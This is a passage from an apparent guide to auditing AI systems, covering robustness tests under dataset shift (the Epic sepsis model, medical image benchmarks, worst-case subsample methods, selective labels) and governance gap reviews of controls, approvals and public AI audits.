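A program produced the pixelated images. Synthetic changes like this are easy to make and repeat, and they need no new labels, because a pixelated dog is still a dog. But the auditor ultimately wants to know how the system handles natural changes.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested their models on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The scores of the 50 ResNet-50 copies varied much less on these photographs than on the pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.002, twice that on ordinary images. The pixelation test would have greatly exaggerated how much the copies differ on natural photographs. For BiT, a larger classifier, the standard deviation on ObjectNet was five times that on ordinary images. Even among synthetic changes, a copy's score on one corruption didn't reliably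 predict its score on another.

Synthetic and natural test results agreed more closely when the models had different designs. BiT did much better than ResNet-50 on both pixelated images (55.5% against 19.7%) and ObjectNet (52.0% against 25.9%). Two classifiers are too few to establish a rule, but D'Amour and colleagues cite other research in which larger models and datasets improved results on a wide range of robustness tests. On this evidence, a synthetic test may help an auditor compare two very different products, but it is a poor way to choose between retrained versions of one product or to estimate the failure rate at a new site.

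At the hospital, a program could insert random typing errors into thousands of messages overnight. But real patients make other mistakes, such as leaving out words when they are in pain or not noticing that the phone misheard their dictation. The auditor can use the program to find weaknesses, then label a few hundred real messages from the new clinic to measure how often those weaknesses affect real messages.

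### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert setting studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

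Much of the gap came from a difference in how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will notice sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. The drop to 0.63 therefore can't be read as the effect of moving the model to a new hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other external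 tests of the same model produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This is a good design for testing any update, because if the two versions had scored different patients, one could have done better only because its patients were easier to predict.

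The alert threshold did not transfer between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed a threshold score of 14, while Emory, in Georgia, would have needed 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. At the settings that caught 60%, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before they had a blood count, because the model can't give reliable scores in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If they counted as misses, the share caught there would be about 42%. Wong and colleagues suggest that results differed between sites partly because of the speed of blood tests, the complexity of patients' illnesses, and whether sepsis began before or after admission. An auditor at a fifth hospital could test how the model handles shifts in these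 factors.

The alerts were live, so they may have prompted clinicians to order more cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the new version could have looked more accurate than it was. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running a silent test, in which the model scored patients in 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and clinicians saw none of the scores.

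They then compared the scores with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition, although the patients and the scores were identical. The number of encounters that counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

They also found that, under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases. This is probably because two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and giving them low scores is easy. This raises the overall AUROC, but doctors on the wards need the model to distinguish between patients who are already ill enough to be admitted.

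### Medical benchmarks with missing images and altered options

Language models often get high scores on medical exam questions. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) investigated how six models did so. They used multiple-choice questions that pair a short patient description with a medical image, and began by removing the image. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM benchmark, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA benchmark.

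A doctor might also answer some of the questions from the description, so this doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-5 got 37.7% without the images and 66.3% with them. GPT-4o, an older model, got 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer. Declining is arguably the safest behaviour, but GPT-4o ranks last when only correct answers count.

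Next, the researchers reordered the answer options. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without images, a difference of ten questions, but rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with images. These results don't support a general claim that reordering the options makes GPT-5 less accurate, because its score fell only when it lacked the images it needed. Average accuracy can also hide changes, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. An auditor should therefore count how many individual answers changed, as in a matched-pair test.

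In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, and GPT-5's score without images dropped to 20%, the same as random guessing. If GPT-5 had memorised the right answers, it should still have picked them, so it was probably relying on patterns in which options appear together.

Finally, they replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The new images may have been harder to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model's failure to use the image may not explain the whole drop.

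Newer models have since replaced those in the study and could score quite differently, but the tests are easy to repeat on whichever version a hospital uses. They also work for text. The auditor of the message-sorting assistant could delete the sentence that makes a message urgent and see whether the assistant still marks it urgent. If it often does, it may be relying on something else, such as the patient's age or the time of day.

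### Moving a safety threshold to new data

The sepsis study showed that a threshold may need adjusting at every site. A test on AI-written medical summaries gave a more favourable result. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a program that shows clinicians important sentences from a patient's record that seem to be missing from the summary. For each document, they measured the share of real omissions that the program failed to show. They set its thresholds so that this share would average at most 15%, with 95% confidence, as long as new documents came from the same source as the old ones.

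They then broke that condition on purpose by applying the thresholds from each of five document collections to the other four. The collections included conversations between doctors and patients, radiology reports and research articles. The average share of omissions not shown stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other.

The omission thresholds held up mainly because the program had failed to show only 2% to 10% of omissions on the collections used to set them, so performance could get worse without exceeding the limit. The threshold for flagging summary statements that the record doesn't support had less margin. When the researchers set it on short hospital discharge records and applied it to long ones, 17.5% of documents contained an unsupported statement that the program hadn't flagged, above the target of 15%. The transferred omission thresholds could also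 make clinicians review more text than necessary.

Changing the labeller made more difference than any of the 20 transfers. An AI model had originally labelled which omissions were real. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the doctor–patient conversations, the share of omissions not shown was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. Fifteen conversations are too few for a precise estimate, but the result resembles the sepsis findings, where the choice of definition changed the score considerably.

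Bedi and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on local examples whenever the type of document changes. For the omission thresholds, this takes at least 19 documents. If the true average were 15%, the probability of finding no failures in 18 documents could be as high as $0.85^{18}$, or 5.4%, so even a perfect result would fall short of 95% confidence. With 19 documents, the maximum is 4.6%. In practice a hospital would want many more, labelled by at least two clinicians who have first agreed on what counts as an omission.

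## Estimating the worst plausible shift from existing data

Suppose the hypothetical hospital plans to add a dictation button to its patient app. Some patients already dictate messages on their phones, but nobody knows how many more will once the button exists. The auditor has no messages from after the change, but can vary the mix of messages in the existing test set, recalculate the miss rate, and search for the most harmful mix within stated limits.

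### What may change and what stays fixed

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) turned this search into a method in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. The auditor chooses the variables $W$ that may change, the variables $Z$ whose distribution must stay the same, and a subsample size $s$ between 0 and 1. The method then finds the worst-case subsample, which is the fraction $s$ of the test cases with the highest expected loss, provided that $Z$ has the same distribution in the subsample as in the whole test set.

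For the dictation button, $W$ is whether the patient dictated the message and $Z$ is the patient's age. Age stays fixed because a new button doesn't change how old patients are. Without that condition, the search could pick out older patients as well as dictated messages, mixing two different changes. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw this happen with a real diagnostic model. The ages in the worst-case subsample differed substantially from those in the data when they let all the model's inputs shift, but stayed the same when they let only the ordering of tests shift.

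The subsample size $s$ limits how much the mix of messages can change. With a subsample of 40%, no kind of message can become more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as common among patients of a given age. A size of 100% allows no change, and smaller sizes allow larger changes.

Let $\mu(W,Z)$ be the expected loss on cases with given values of $W$ and $Z$, and let $h(W,Z)$, a number from 0 to 1, be the share of those cases that goes into the subsample. The worst-case risk is

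$$R_s = \sup_{h}\ \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\mid Z\big] = s.$$

The condition on the right makes the search take the same fraction of every age group, so the age distribution stays the same. Dividing by $s$ turns the total loss in the subsample into an average.

The auditor can calculate the worst-case risk from a quantile instead of trying every possible subsample. Within each age group, the auditor sorts the messages by expected loss and finds the cut-off that separates the worst fraction $s$ from the rest. The auditor then averages the amount by which each message's expected loss exceeds the cut-off, counting messages below it as zero. Dividing that average by $s$ and adding the cut-off gives the group's worst-case risk. The overall figure is the average across age groups.

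### Claim (a) when more patients dictate

In the hypothetical test set, patients under 65 send 70% of the urgent messages and older patients send 30%. Each group dictates 20% of its messages. The assistant misses few messages except those that older patients dictate, perhaps because the phone transcribes their speech less accurately. The table shows how the mix changes in the worst 40%.

| Urgent messages | Miss rate | Share now | Share in worst 40%, age fixed | Share in worst 40%, age free |
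|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, typed | 2% | 56% | 35% | 0% |
| Under 65, dictated | 4% | 14% | 35% | 35% |
| 65 or over, typed | 3% | 24% | 15% | 50% |
| 65 or over, dictated | 30% | 6% | 15% | 15% |
| Overall miss rate | | 4.2% | 7.05% | 7.4% |

The current rate of 4.2% is within the overall limit of 5%. But the second half of claim (a), which allows at most 10% in any sizeable group, already fails because the assistant misses 11.8% of all dictated messages. An ordinary subgroup test would show that. The worst-case calculation shows whether the overall rate would also exceed its limit if dictation became more common.

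With age fixed, the search selects 40% of each age group. It takes all the dictated messages, which make up 20% of the group, and fills the other 20% with typed ones, so dictated messages rise from a fifth of the group to half of the selection. For older patients, the cut-off is 3%. Dictated messages exceed it by 27 percentage points and make up a fifth of the group, so the average excess is 5.4 points. Dividing by the selected share, 0.4, gives 13.5 points, and adding the cut-off gives 16.5%. The figure for younger patients is 3%. The weighted average of the two is 7.05%, so the system fails the overall limit too.

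If patients' ages can shift as well, the figure for the worst 40% of messages is 7.4%, and older patients send 65% of those messages instead of 30%. This figure would be relevant if the hospital were about to take over a clinic for older people. Using it to assess the dictation button would mean attributing the effect of a change in the patients to the new feature.

The verdict depends on the subsample size the auditor chose. With age fixed, the overall miss rate passes 5% once patients dictate about 28% of their messages. The hospital can more easily discuss whether a rise from 20% to 28% is likely than whether 40% is the right subsample size.

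### Why a simple estimate is biased

With four kinds of message and enough messages of each kind, the auditor can calculate the miss rate for each and put the rates straight into the formula. But age is a number rather than two groups, and the auditor may also want to include language, illness and time of day. Most combinations would then have few messages or none, so the auditor would have to train a second model to predict the expected loss for each combination.

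Subbaswamy and colleagues explain that inserting these predictions into the formula can give a substantially biased answer. Flexible models need a lot of data to become accurate, and their developers usually constrain them so that they don't fit random quirks in the training examples. This constraint pulls the predictions for small, unusual groups towards the average, and those groups matter most in a worst-case search. Suppose the second model predicts a miss rate of 20% for older patients' dictated messages, when the true rate is 30%. The estimate for the worst 40% would then be 5.55% instead of 7.05%.

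To correct this, the method compares the predictions with the actual losses in the selected subsample and adds the average difference. In the example, the assistant's miss rate on older patients' dictated messages is 10 percentage points higher than predicted. Those messages make up 15% of the subsample, so the correction adds 1.5 points and brings the estimate back to 7.05%. The method also splits the data into parts and predicts the losses in each part with a model trained on the other parts. Otherwise the second model could partly memorise those losses.

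The correction cannot make up for a small sample. If the test set has 1,000 urgent messages, only 60 are dictated by older patients. With 18 misses among them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 42%. That uncertainty alone puts the worst-case estimate between about 5.5% and 8.9%.

### The check at a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis. They had records of 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. They trained the model on most of these records and kept 10,000 patients for the evaluation. In the evaluation, whether a clinician ordered a laboratory test could change, while demographics and disease status stayed fixed.

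Hospital B, in the same network, had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. The worst-case subsample of Hospital A's data reached an ordering rate of 23% when it made up 39% of the data. The model's estimated accuracy on that subsample was close to its actual accuracy at Hospital B, which was well within the 95% confidence interval.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison between two related hospitals. The researchers used Hospital B's ordering rate to choose the size of 39%, and an auditor with no data from the new setting may not know the equivalent rate. Accuracy can also be high for a useless model, since one that never diagnosed sepsis would be right about 98% of the time.

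The worst-case subsamples also showed when the model was likely to fail. In smaller and worse subsamples, the link between having sepsis and getting the test was weaker. The model had learned to treat a test order as a sign of illness, so it did worse where clinicians tested widely. Even so, doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly, and the model did better on every subsample than qSOFA, a simple score that clinicians already use. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that reviewers could turn such findings into a warning label, such as one advising against using the model at hospitals that test nearly everyone.

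### The worst group above a given size

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a method that holds no variables fixed, which is useful when an auditor does not know which ones will change. The auditor chooses a set of attributes, considers every group that they can define and that makes up at least a given share of the data, and estimates the model's average loss on the worst one. This covers combinations of attributes that nobody thought to test, such as older patients who dictate at night.

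They also reverse the calculation. The auditor states the highest acceptable loss, and the method finds the smallest group size at which even the worst group stays within it. A small result is good because only groups smaller than that can exceed the limit. For the hospital, with age and dictation both free to change, the result is about 73%. A group containing nearly three-quarters of the urgent messages can reach the 5% limit, so the assistant has very little margin.

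Li and colleagues applied the method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. On the worst 5% of patients, the prediction error was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well as three more complex methods at every group size, including the smallest.

Another experiment tested whether the worst case predicts later performance. Four image classifiers sorted satellite photographs into 62 types of land use. On photographs taken up to 2013, all four were right about 60% of the time, and DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. A model based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, did best on the worst-case estimate. On photographs from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. All four did worst on Africa, where the CLIP model was right 38% of the time and the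 others 31% to 33%. The researchers had included the CLIP model because earlier work suggested it was robust, so the prediction was not blind. But an auditor who chose only by average loss on the older photographs would have picked the model that was least accurate on the new ones.

Li and colleagues also argue that the 2021 estimator's correction doesn't properly handle errors in the estimated cut-off and that the proof contains mistakes. They propose a different correction. An auditor can try both corrections on the same data and treat a large gap between the results as a warning.

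### Ruling out implausible changes

A worst case can be so extreme that it is of no use to the auditee. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a simulated example in which clinicians order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If the auditor picks a subsample size below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital would behave this way, but the data contain enough untested sick patients and tested healthy ones to fill the subsample.

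They instead describe the change with a few adjustable numbers and limit how large those numbers can get. The permitted changes form a robustness set. For a yes-or-no variable, the numbers shift its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". The auditor could use one number for a general rise in testing and another for an extra rise among sick patients. A tight limit on the second number would exclude the absurd hospital.

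In the dictation example, the odds that a message is dictated are now 1 to 4. If the hospital's staff believe the button could at most double these odds, to 1 to 2, the worst case is that patients dictate a third of their messages. The overall miss rate would then be 5.5%, which still fails but is much closer to the limit than 7.05%. The auditor could also have reached this figure with a subsample of 60%, because only one variable changes, and by the same amount in both age groups. Robustness sets help more when several variables change at once, or when one group could change more than another.

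To find the worst change in the set, Thams and colleagues approximate the expected loss after a change $\delta$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

Here $g$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number starts to change, and $H$ describes how those rates change. The auditor can estimate both from existing data. Reweighting each case and recalculating the loss is more direct, but a few rare cases can get enormous weights and make the answer unstable. The approximation avoids this but becomes less accurate as the changes get larger.

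In a test on computer-generated faces, a classifier identified gender with 91.2% accuracy. The researchers varied 31 numbers that controlled how often features such as baldness or lipstick occurred in different groups. In 100 runs, the approximation found changes that reduced accuracy to 87.4% on average, while a search using weights reduced it only to 88.9%. When the researchers allowed changes four times as large, accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points. The auditor therefore still has to justify the limit on the size of the changes. But a nurse or an app designer can judge a limit on the odds of dictation more easily than most people can judge the size of a subsample.

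### Cases missing from the data

All three methods reweight existing cases, so they can't show what happens in kinds of cases that the data lack. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department records can't reliably predict a model's performance in an intensive care unit, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department. If no message in the hospital's test set is in Portuguese, no subsample will show how the assistant handles Portuguese.

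Reweighting also assumes that the loss on each kind of case stays the same. The figure of 7.05% holds only if the assistant still misses 30% of the messages that older patients dictate. If the app's new button uses worse speech recognition than patients' phones do now, the real rate could be higher than 7.05%. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case loss can be misleadingly optimistic if the specified changes leave out important ones. An auditor should therefore report the result as "the worst case if only the share of dictated messages changes", and test the new button with a few volunteers before launch.

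### Outcomes recorded only for some people

The methods so far also require the right answer for every test case, but organisations often learn it only for people they have selected. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a hospital gets a test result only if a clinician orders the test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can hide failures in groups that are rarely selected.

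Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, deal with selective labels and a change in the inputs together. Their method needs more than the previous ones, because the auditor must have cases from the new setting, although not their right answers. Let $L$ be the loss on a case, and let $D$ be 1 if someone recorded its right answer and 0 otherwise. For cases with inputs $X$, $q(X)$ is the chance that someone in the old setting records the answer, and $r(X)$ is how many times as common such cases are in the new setting as in the old one. The expected loss in the new setting is

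$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\,r(X)\,D\,L\,/\,q(X)\,\big].$$

Multiplying by $r(X)$ gives more weight to cases that are more common in the new setting, and dividing by $q(X)$ does the same for cases whose answers people rarely record.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 urgent messages, 800 typed and 200 dictated, and nurses later recheck half of the typed ones but only a tenth of the dictated ones. The assistant's miss rate among the 420 rechecked messages is about 2.8%, below the true 4.2%, because the nurses rechecked so few dictated messages. To correct for this, each rechecked typed message should count as 2 messages and each rechecked dictated one as 10. At a new clinic where patients dictate half their messages, multiplying by $r(X)$ changes these weights to 1.25 and 25, and the estimate becomes 7.05%. But the 20 dictated messages now make up half of the total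 weight, and one more miss among them would raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

To make the estimate more stable, Ulichney and Coston combine the weights with a model that predicts the loss. They tested this on US intensive care records, using one hospital as the old setting and three with different patients as the new ones. When they simulated the outcomes so they knew the right answer, their estimator had the least bias at all three new hospitals. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be badly wrong. With real outcomes, the estimators often disagreed, and nobody could check which was right because the missing test results don't exist.

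The method relies on two assumptions that the data can't confirm. The first is that, within the old setting, whether someone records the answer depends only on information the auditor has. If nurses recheck messages that worry them for reasons they don't write down, the weights will be wrong. In simulations of this problem, every estimator became more biased as the hidden influence grew. The second assumption is that cases with the same inputs have the same chance of each outcome in both settings.

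Every kind of case also needs some chance of being checked. Nurses at the hospital naturally look at messages marked urgent. If nobody rechecks the rest, the records will contain no examples of urgent messages wrongly marked routine, and no weighting can recover them. The auditor would then have to ask nurses to read a random sample of the routine messages.

### An error limit that failed when the mix of decisions changed

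A statistical guarantee can also fail under a shift that is easy to describe. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, studied compressed language models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. The models decided whether to accept or reject statements extracted from patients' case reports. If a compressed model scored one answer much higher than the other, the system used that answer. Otherwise, it passed the case to the full-sized model. The researchers used 1,250 decisions to set the threshold for using a compressed model's answer, so that at most 5% of the answers used would differ from the full model's. This limit covered only disagreement with the full model, which could itself be wrong.

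On 1,250 other decisions with the same mix of cases, all eleven models stayed within the limit, and the highest rate of disagreement was 3.9%. But the rates differed widely between acceptances and rejections. The compressed version of OpenBioLLM-70B disagreed with the full version on 17.4% of the rejections it was allowed to make. Lazem and Teahan found that a single threshold could let the overall rate exceed its target when they varied the proportions of acceptances and rejections.

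The cause is a change in the mix of decisions, much like the change in the hospital's mix of messages when a new clinic joins. If a model disagrees on 2% of acceptances and 17% of rejections, its overall disagreement rate rises from 3.5% to 8% when rejections increase from 10% to 40% of its decisions.

Separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections limited disagreement in every mix tested, but the compressed models could decide fewer cases as a result. Three of the eleven had to pass every rejection to the full model, two because they made too few rejections to certify and one because it disagreed too often.

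## Checking rules and controls against practice

To test the hospital's claim (c), on fault reports and the off switch, the auditor has to compare the hospital's rules with what its staff do. In this gap review, the auditor lists the duties and matches each to a control, an owner and a piece of evidence. The auditor then judges whether each control is well designed and tests whether it worked over a period, such as six months.

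### Listing the duties

The auditor should note when each duty takes effect, because a missing control breaks the law only if the duty already applies.

Whether a gap is also a breach depends on when the rule takes effect. The EU AI Act sets binding duties for providers of high-risk systems in areas such as accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight (Driouich, Cao et al., 2026, *ComplianceAtlas*). Providers must keep logs for at least six months. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until the duties apply to a system, an auditor can report its missing logs as a gap but not as a breach of those rules.

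Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests. Developers can also choose to sign a related code of practice. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and the board or an equivalent body must receive the results. Under the code, each company decides who does the assessing.

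An organisation's own policy can be stricter than the law and apply sooner. Suppose a hospital's policy requires a safety officer, who receives all fault reports and must approve every model update before anyone installs it.

The auditor also needs a complete list of AI systems, since nobody can check duties for a system they don't know about. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports on an audit of 10 government agencies in New South Wales, Australia. All 10 keep an AI register, but only four record the AI they have formally assessed. An auditor can compare a register with purchase records and network traffic. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) made a similar check with monitoring data. Ontario had approved one generative AI website for its staff, but other popular sites accounted for 94% of their use.

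### Matching each duty to a control

The table shows the result for three of the hypothetical hospital's duties.

| Duty | Control | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault report reaches the safety officer within 24 hours | Staff email a mailbox that the officer reads on weekdays | Safety officer | Times at which staff sent reports and the officer opened them |
| The safety officer can switch the assistant off | An off switch in the administration software | Head of IT | The officer's access rights, the record of the last trial |
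| The safety officer approves every model update | A signed form before installation | Safety officer | The installation log, the signed forms |

An empty cell already counts as a finding. The owner should be a person the auditor can meet, because a policy may list only a job title, and whoever held that job may have left months ago.

### Could the control work?

A control is well designed if it fulfils the duty whenever everyone follows it. The hospital's mailbox fails this test. If a nurse reports a fault at 6 p.m. on Friday and the officer opens the mailbox at 9 a.m. on Monday, the report takes 63 hours to reach the officer. The auditor can conclude without sampling any records that the control can't support claim (c).

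A walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one real case from beginning to end, often reveals less obvious flaws. The auditor might pick the most recent fault report, ask the nurse to show how she sent it, find the email and ask the officer what happened next. Interviews help explain what the auditor sees, especially if the nurse, the officer and the IT staff answer separately. "What did you do last time?" is better than "What is the procedure?", because people can answer the second by reciting the policy.

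In a walkthrough of the latest model update, the auditor finds a signed approval form but notices that the installation software doesn't check for one, so the control depends on staff remembering to ask for approval. That may be good enough if updates are rare, but the auditor can't tell from one successful case how often staff forget.

### Did it work over the period?

The hospital's installation log lists 25 model updates in six months. The auditor looks for the approval form for each and finds 21. The other four updates, or 16%, have none, so the hospital broke its own policy. The auditor must start from the log rather than the forms, because checking only the forms would miss any update that has none.

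Since the auditor checked every logged update, the 16% is exact for the log. If the 25 had been a random sample from several hundred, the true share without approval could plausibly be from about 5% to 36%. Finding no unapproved updates in a sample of that size would also be weak evidence of compliance, because if 5% of all updates lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 28% of the time.

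The log may be incomplete too. Suppose the model's developer recorded 28 updates, three of which are missing from the hospital's log. If nobody approved those either, the failure rate is 7 in 28, or 25%.

The auditor then asks why the four approvals are missing. The developer installed three of the updates automatically at weekends, when nobody at the hospital was there to ask for a form. The hospital can prevent this by blocking automatic installation, but not by reminding staff about the policy. The fourth update was an urgent repair, which the officer says she remembers approving by telephone, but nobody recorded the approval.

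A signed form doesn't prove that the officer checked anything. The auditor can find out by repeating the control, which is called reperformance. If the policy requires the officer to confirm that a new version misses at most 5% of urgent messages, the auditor can rerun that test on a few approved versions. A version that misses 7% should not have been approved, even if its form is complete.

The missing approvals don't refute claim (c), which concerns fault reports and the off switch. But they make it harder for the officer to act on a report, because she may not know that an update preceded the fault or which version to restore. To test the claim, the auditor compares when staff sent fault reports with when the officer opened them. If few real reports exist, the auditor can send test reports or stage a whole incident, as the next section describes.

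### Four kinds of governance gap

The auditor should record what kind of gap each finding is, because the remedies differ.

| Gap | Hypothetical hospital example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | No rule limits the number of false alarms | Set a requirement |
| Duty without a control | Policy requires a check for prompt injection after each update, but nobody has set one up | Create a check and give it an owner |
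| Control without evidence | The officer approves an urgent repair by telephone and nobody records it | Keep a record |
| Control that fails | The developer installs three updates without the required approval | Find the cause and redesign or enforce the control |

If there is no evidence that a control works, the auditor should report that it can't be verified, not that it failed, because it may still be working. Missing rules are easy to overlook, since an organisation can follow every rule it has and still have none for an important risk.

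### How well software finds gaps

Organisations often describe their controls in questionnaires, and Driouich and colleagues, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, built a program that looks for gaps in the answers. It uses a list of 20 types of gap, six of which concern robustness. A hospital would have all six if it

- never defined what reliable or stable behaviour means for its assistant,
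- did no adversarial testing, such as tests for prompt injection,
- had no dependable measure of how uncertain an answer is,
- knew of a possible bias but did nothing about it,
- didn't monitor the live system for changes in the data or the model, or
- had no way to return to an earlier version or keep working after a failure.

The first comes closest to a missing duty, because nobody has stated what the system must achieve. The other five are missing controls. None of the six is a case where a control exists but fails in practice.

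The program first searches each answer for key phrases. For instance, "no automated monitoring" signals a gap, and words such as "roadmap" or "partially" can cancel an otherwise positive answer. A language model classifies answers that the rules can't settle. It then reads all the answers together and removes a flagged gap if another answer clearly confirms that the control exists.

Driouich and colleagues tested the program on 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems, in which two experts had found 37 gaps. The program's precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.865 correspond to finding 32 of the 37 gaps and reporting eight that the experts had not found. GPT-4o, given the list of gap types and a few examples, did much worse, with scores that correspond to finding 24 of the gaps and reporting 29 that the experts had not found. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.831 for the program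 and 0.533 for GPT-4o.

This result is promising, but the test was very small. Five of the 20 gap types never occurred in it, and the researchers did not formally measure how often the two experts agreed. They also checked their gap types against real questionnaires while developing the list, and they don't report whether the test reused any of them. If it did, the program may do worse on answers from other organisations.

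A more basic limit is that the program reads only what an organisation writes about itself. If the hospital answers that its safety officer approves every model update, nothing in that answer would lead the program to report a gap. The auditor found the four missing approvals only by comparing the forms with the installation log. Driouich and colleagues describe the program as support for experts and warn that it could give false assurance. The program could still help an auditor decide which controls to examine first.

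### New York City's hiring law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, which regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Each year, an independent auditor must compare how the software selects or scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Employers must publish a summary of this audit and tell candidates that they use the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

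The Comptroller's staff checked enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. They interviewed officials, read policies, and called the city's 311 information line with test complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Neither account gives the number of calls, so the 75% could be three calls out of four. The test still casts doubt on the city's figures, because the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few.

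The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published bias audits. The department had found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies published the results. The department's staff had a well-designed, formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but they used neither the workbook nor the office's help.

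The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published bias audits, so the review could not show how many employers had ignored the law altogether. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" a decision, and that companies essentially judge this for themselves. An employer that decides its tool doesn't meet that test has no duty to publish anything, and better enforcement of the audit requirement can't help unless someone checks that decision.

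The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but denied there was evidence of widespread violations. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations proactively, or to investigate all 17 potential problems the Comptroller had found. The public may therefore never learn how many of them were real violations.

### National audits of government systems

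The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that only three of the nine met all its basic requirements. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of these, the National Office for Identity Data, couldn't independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly.

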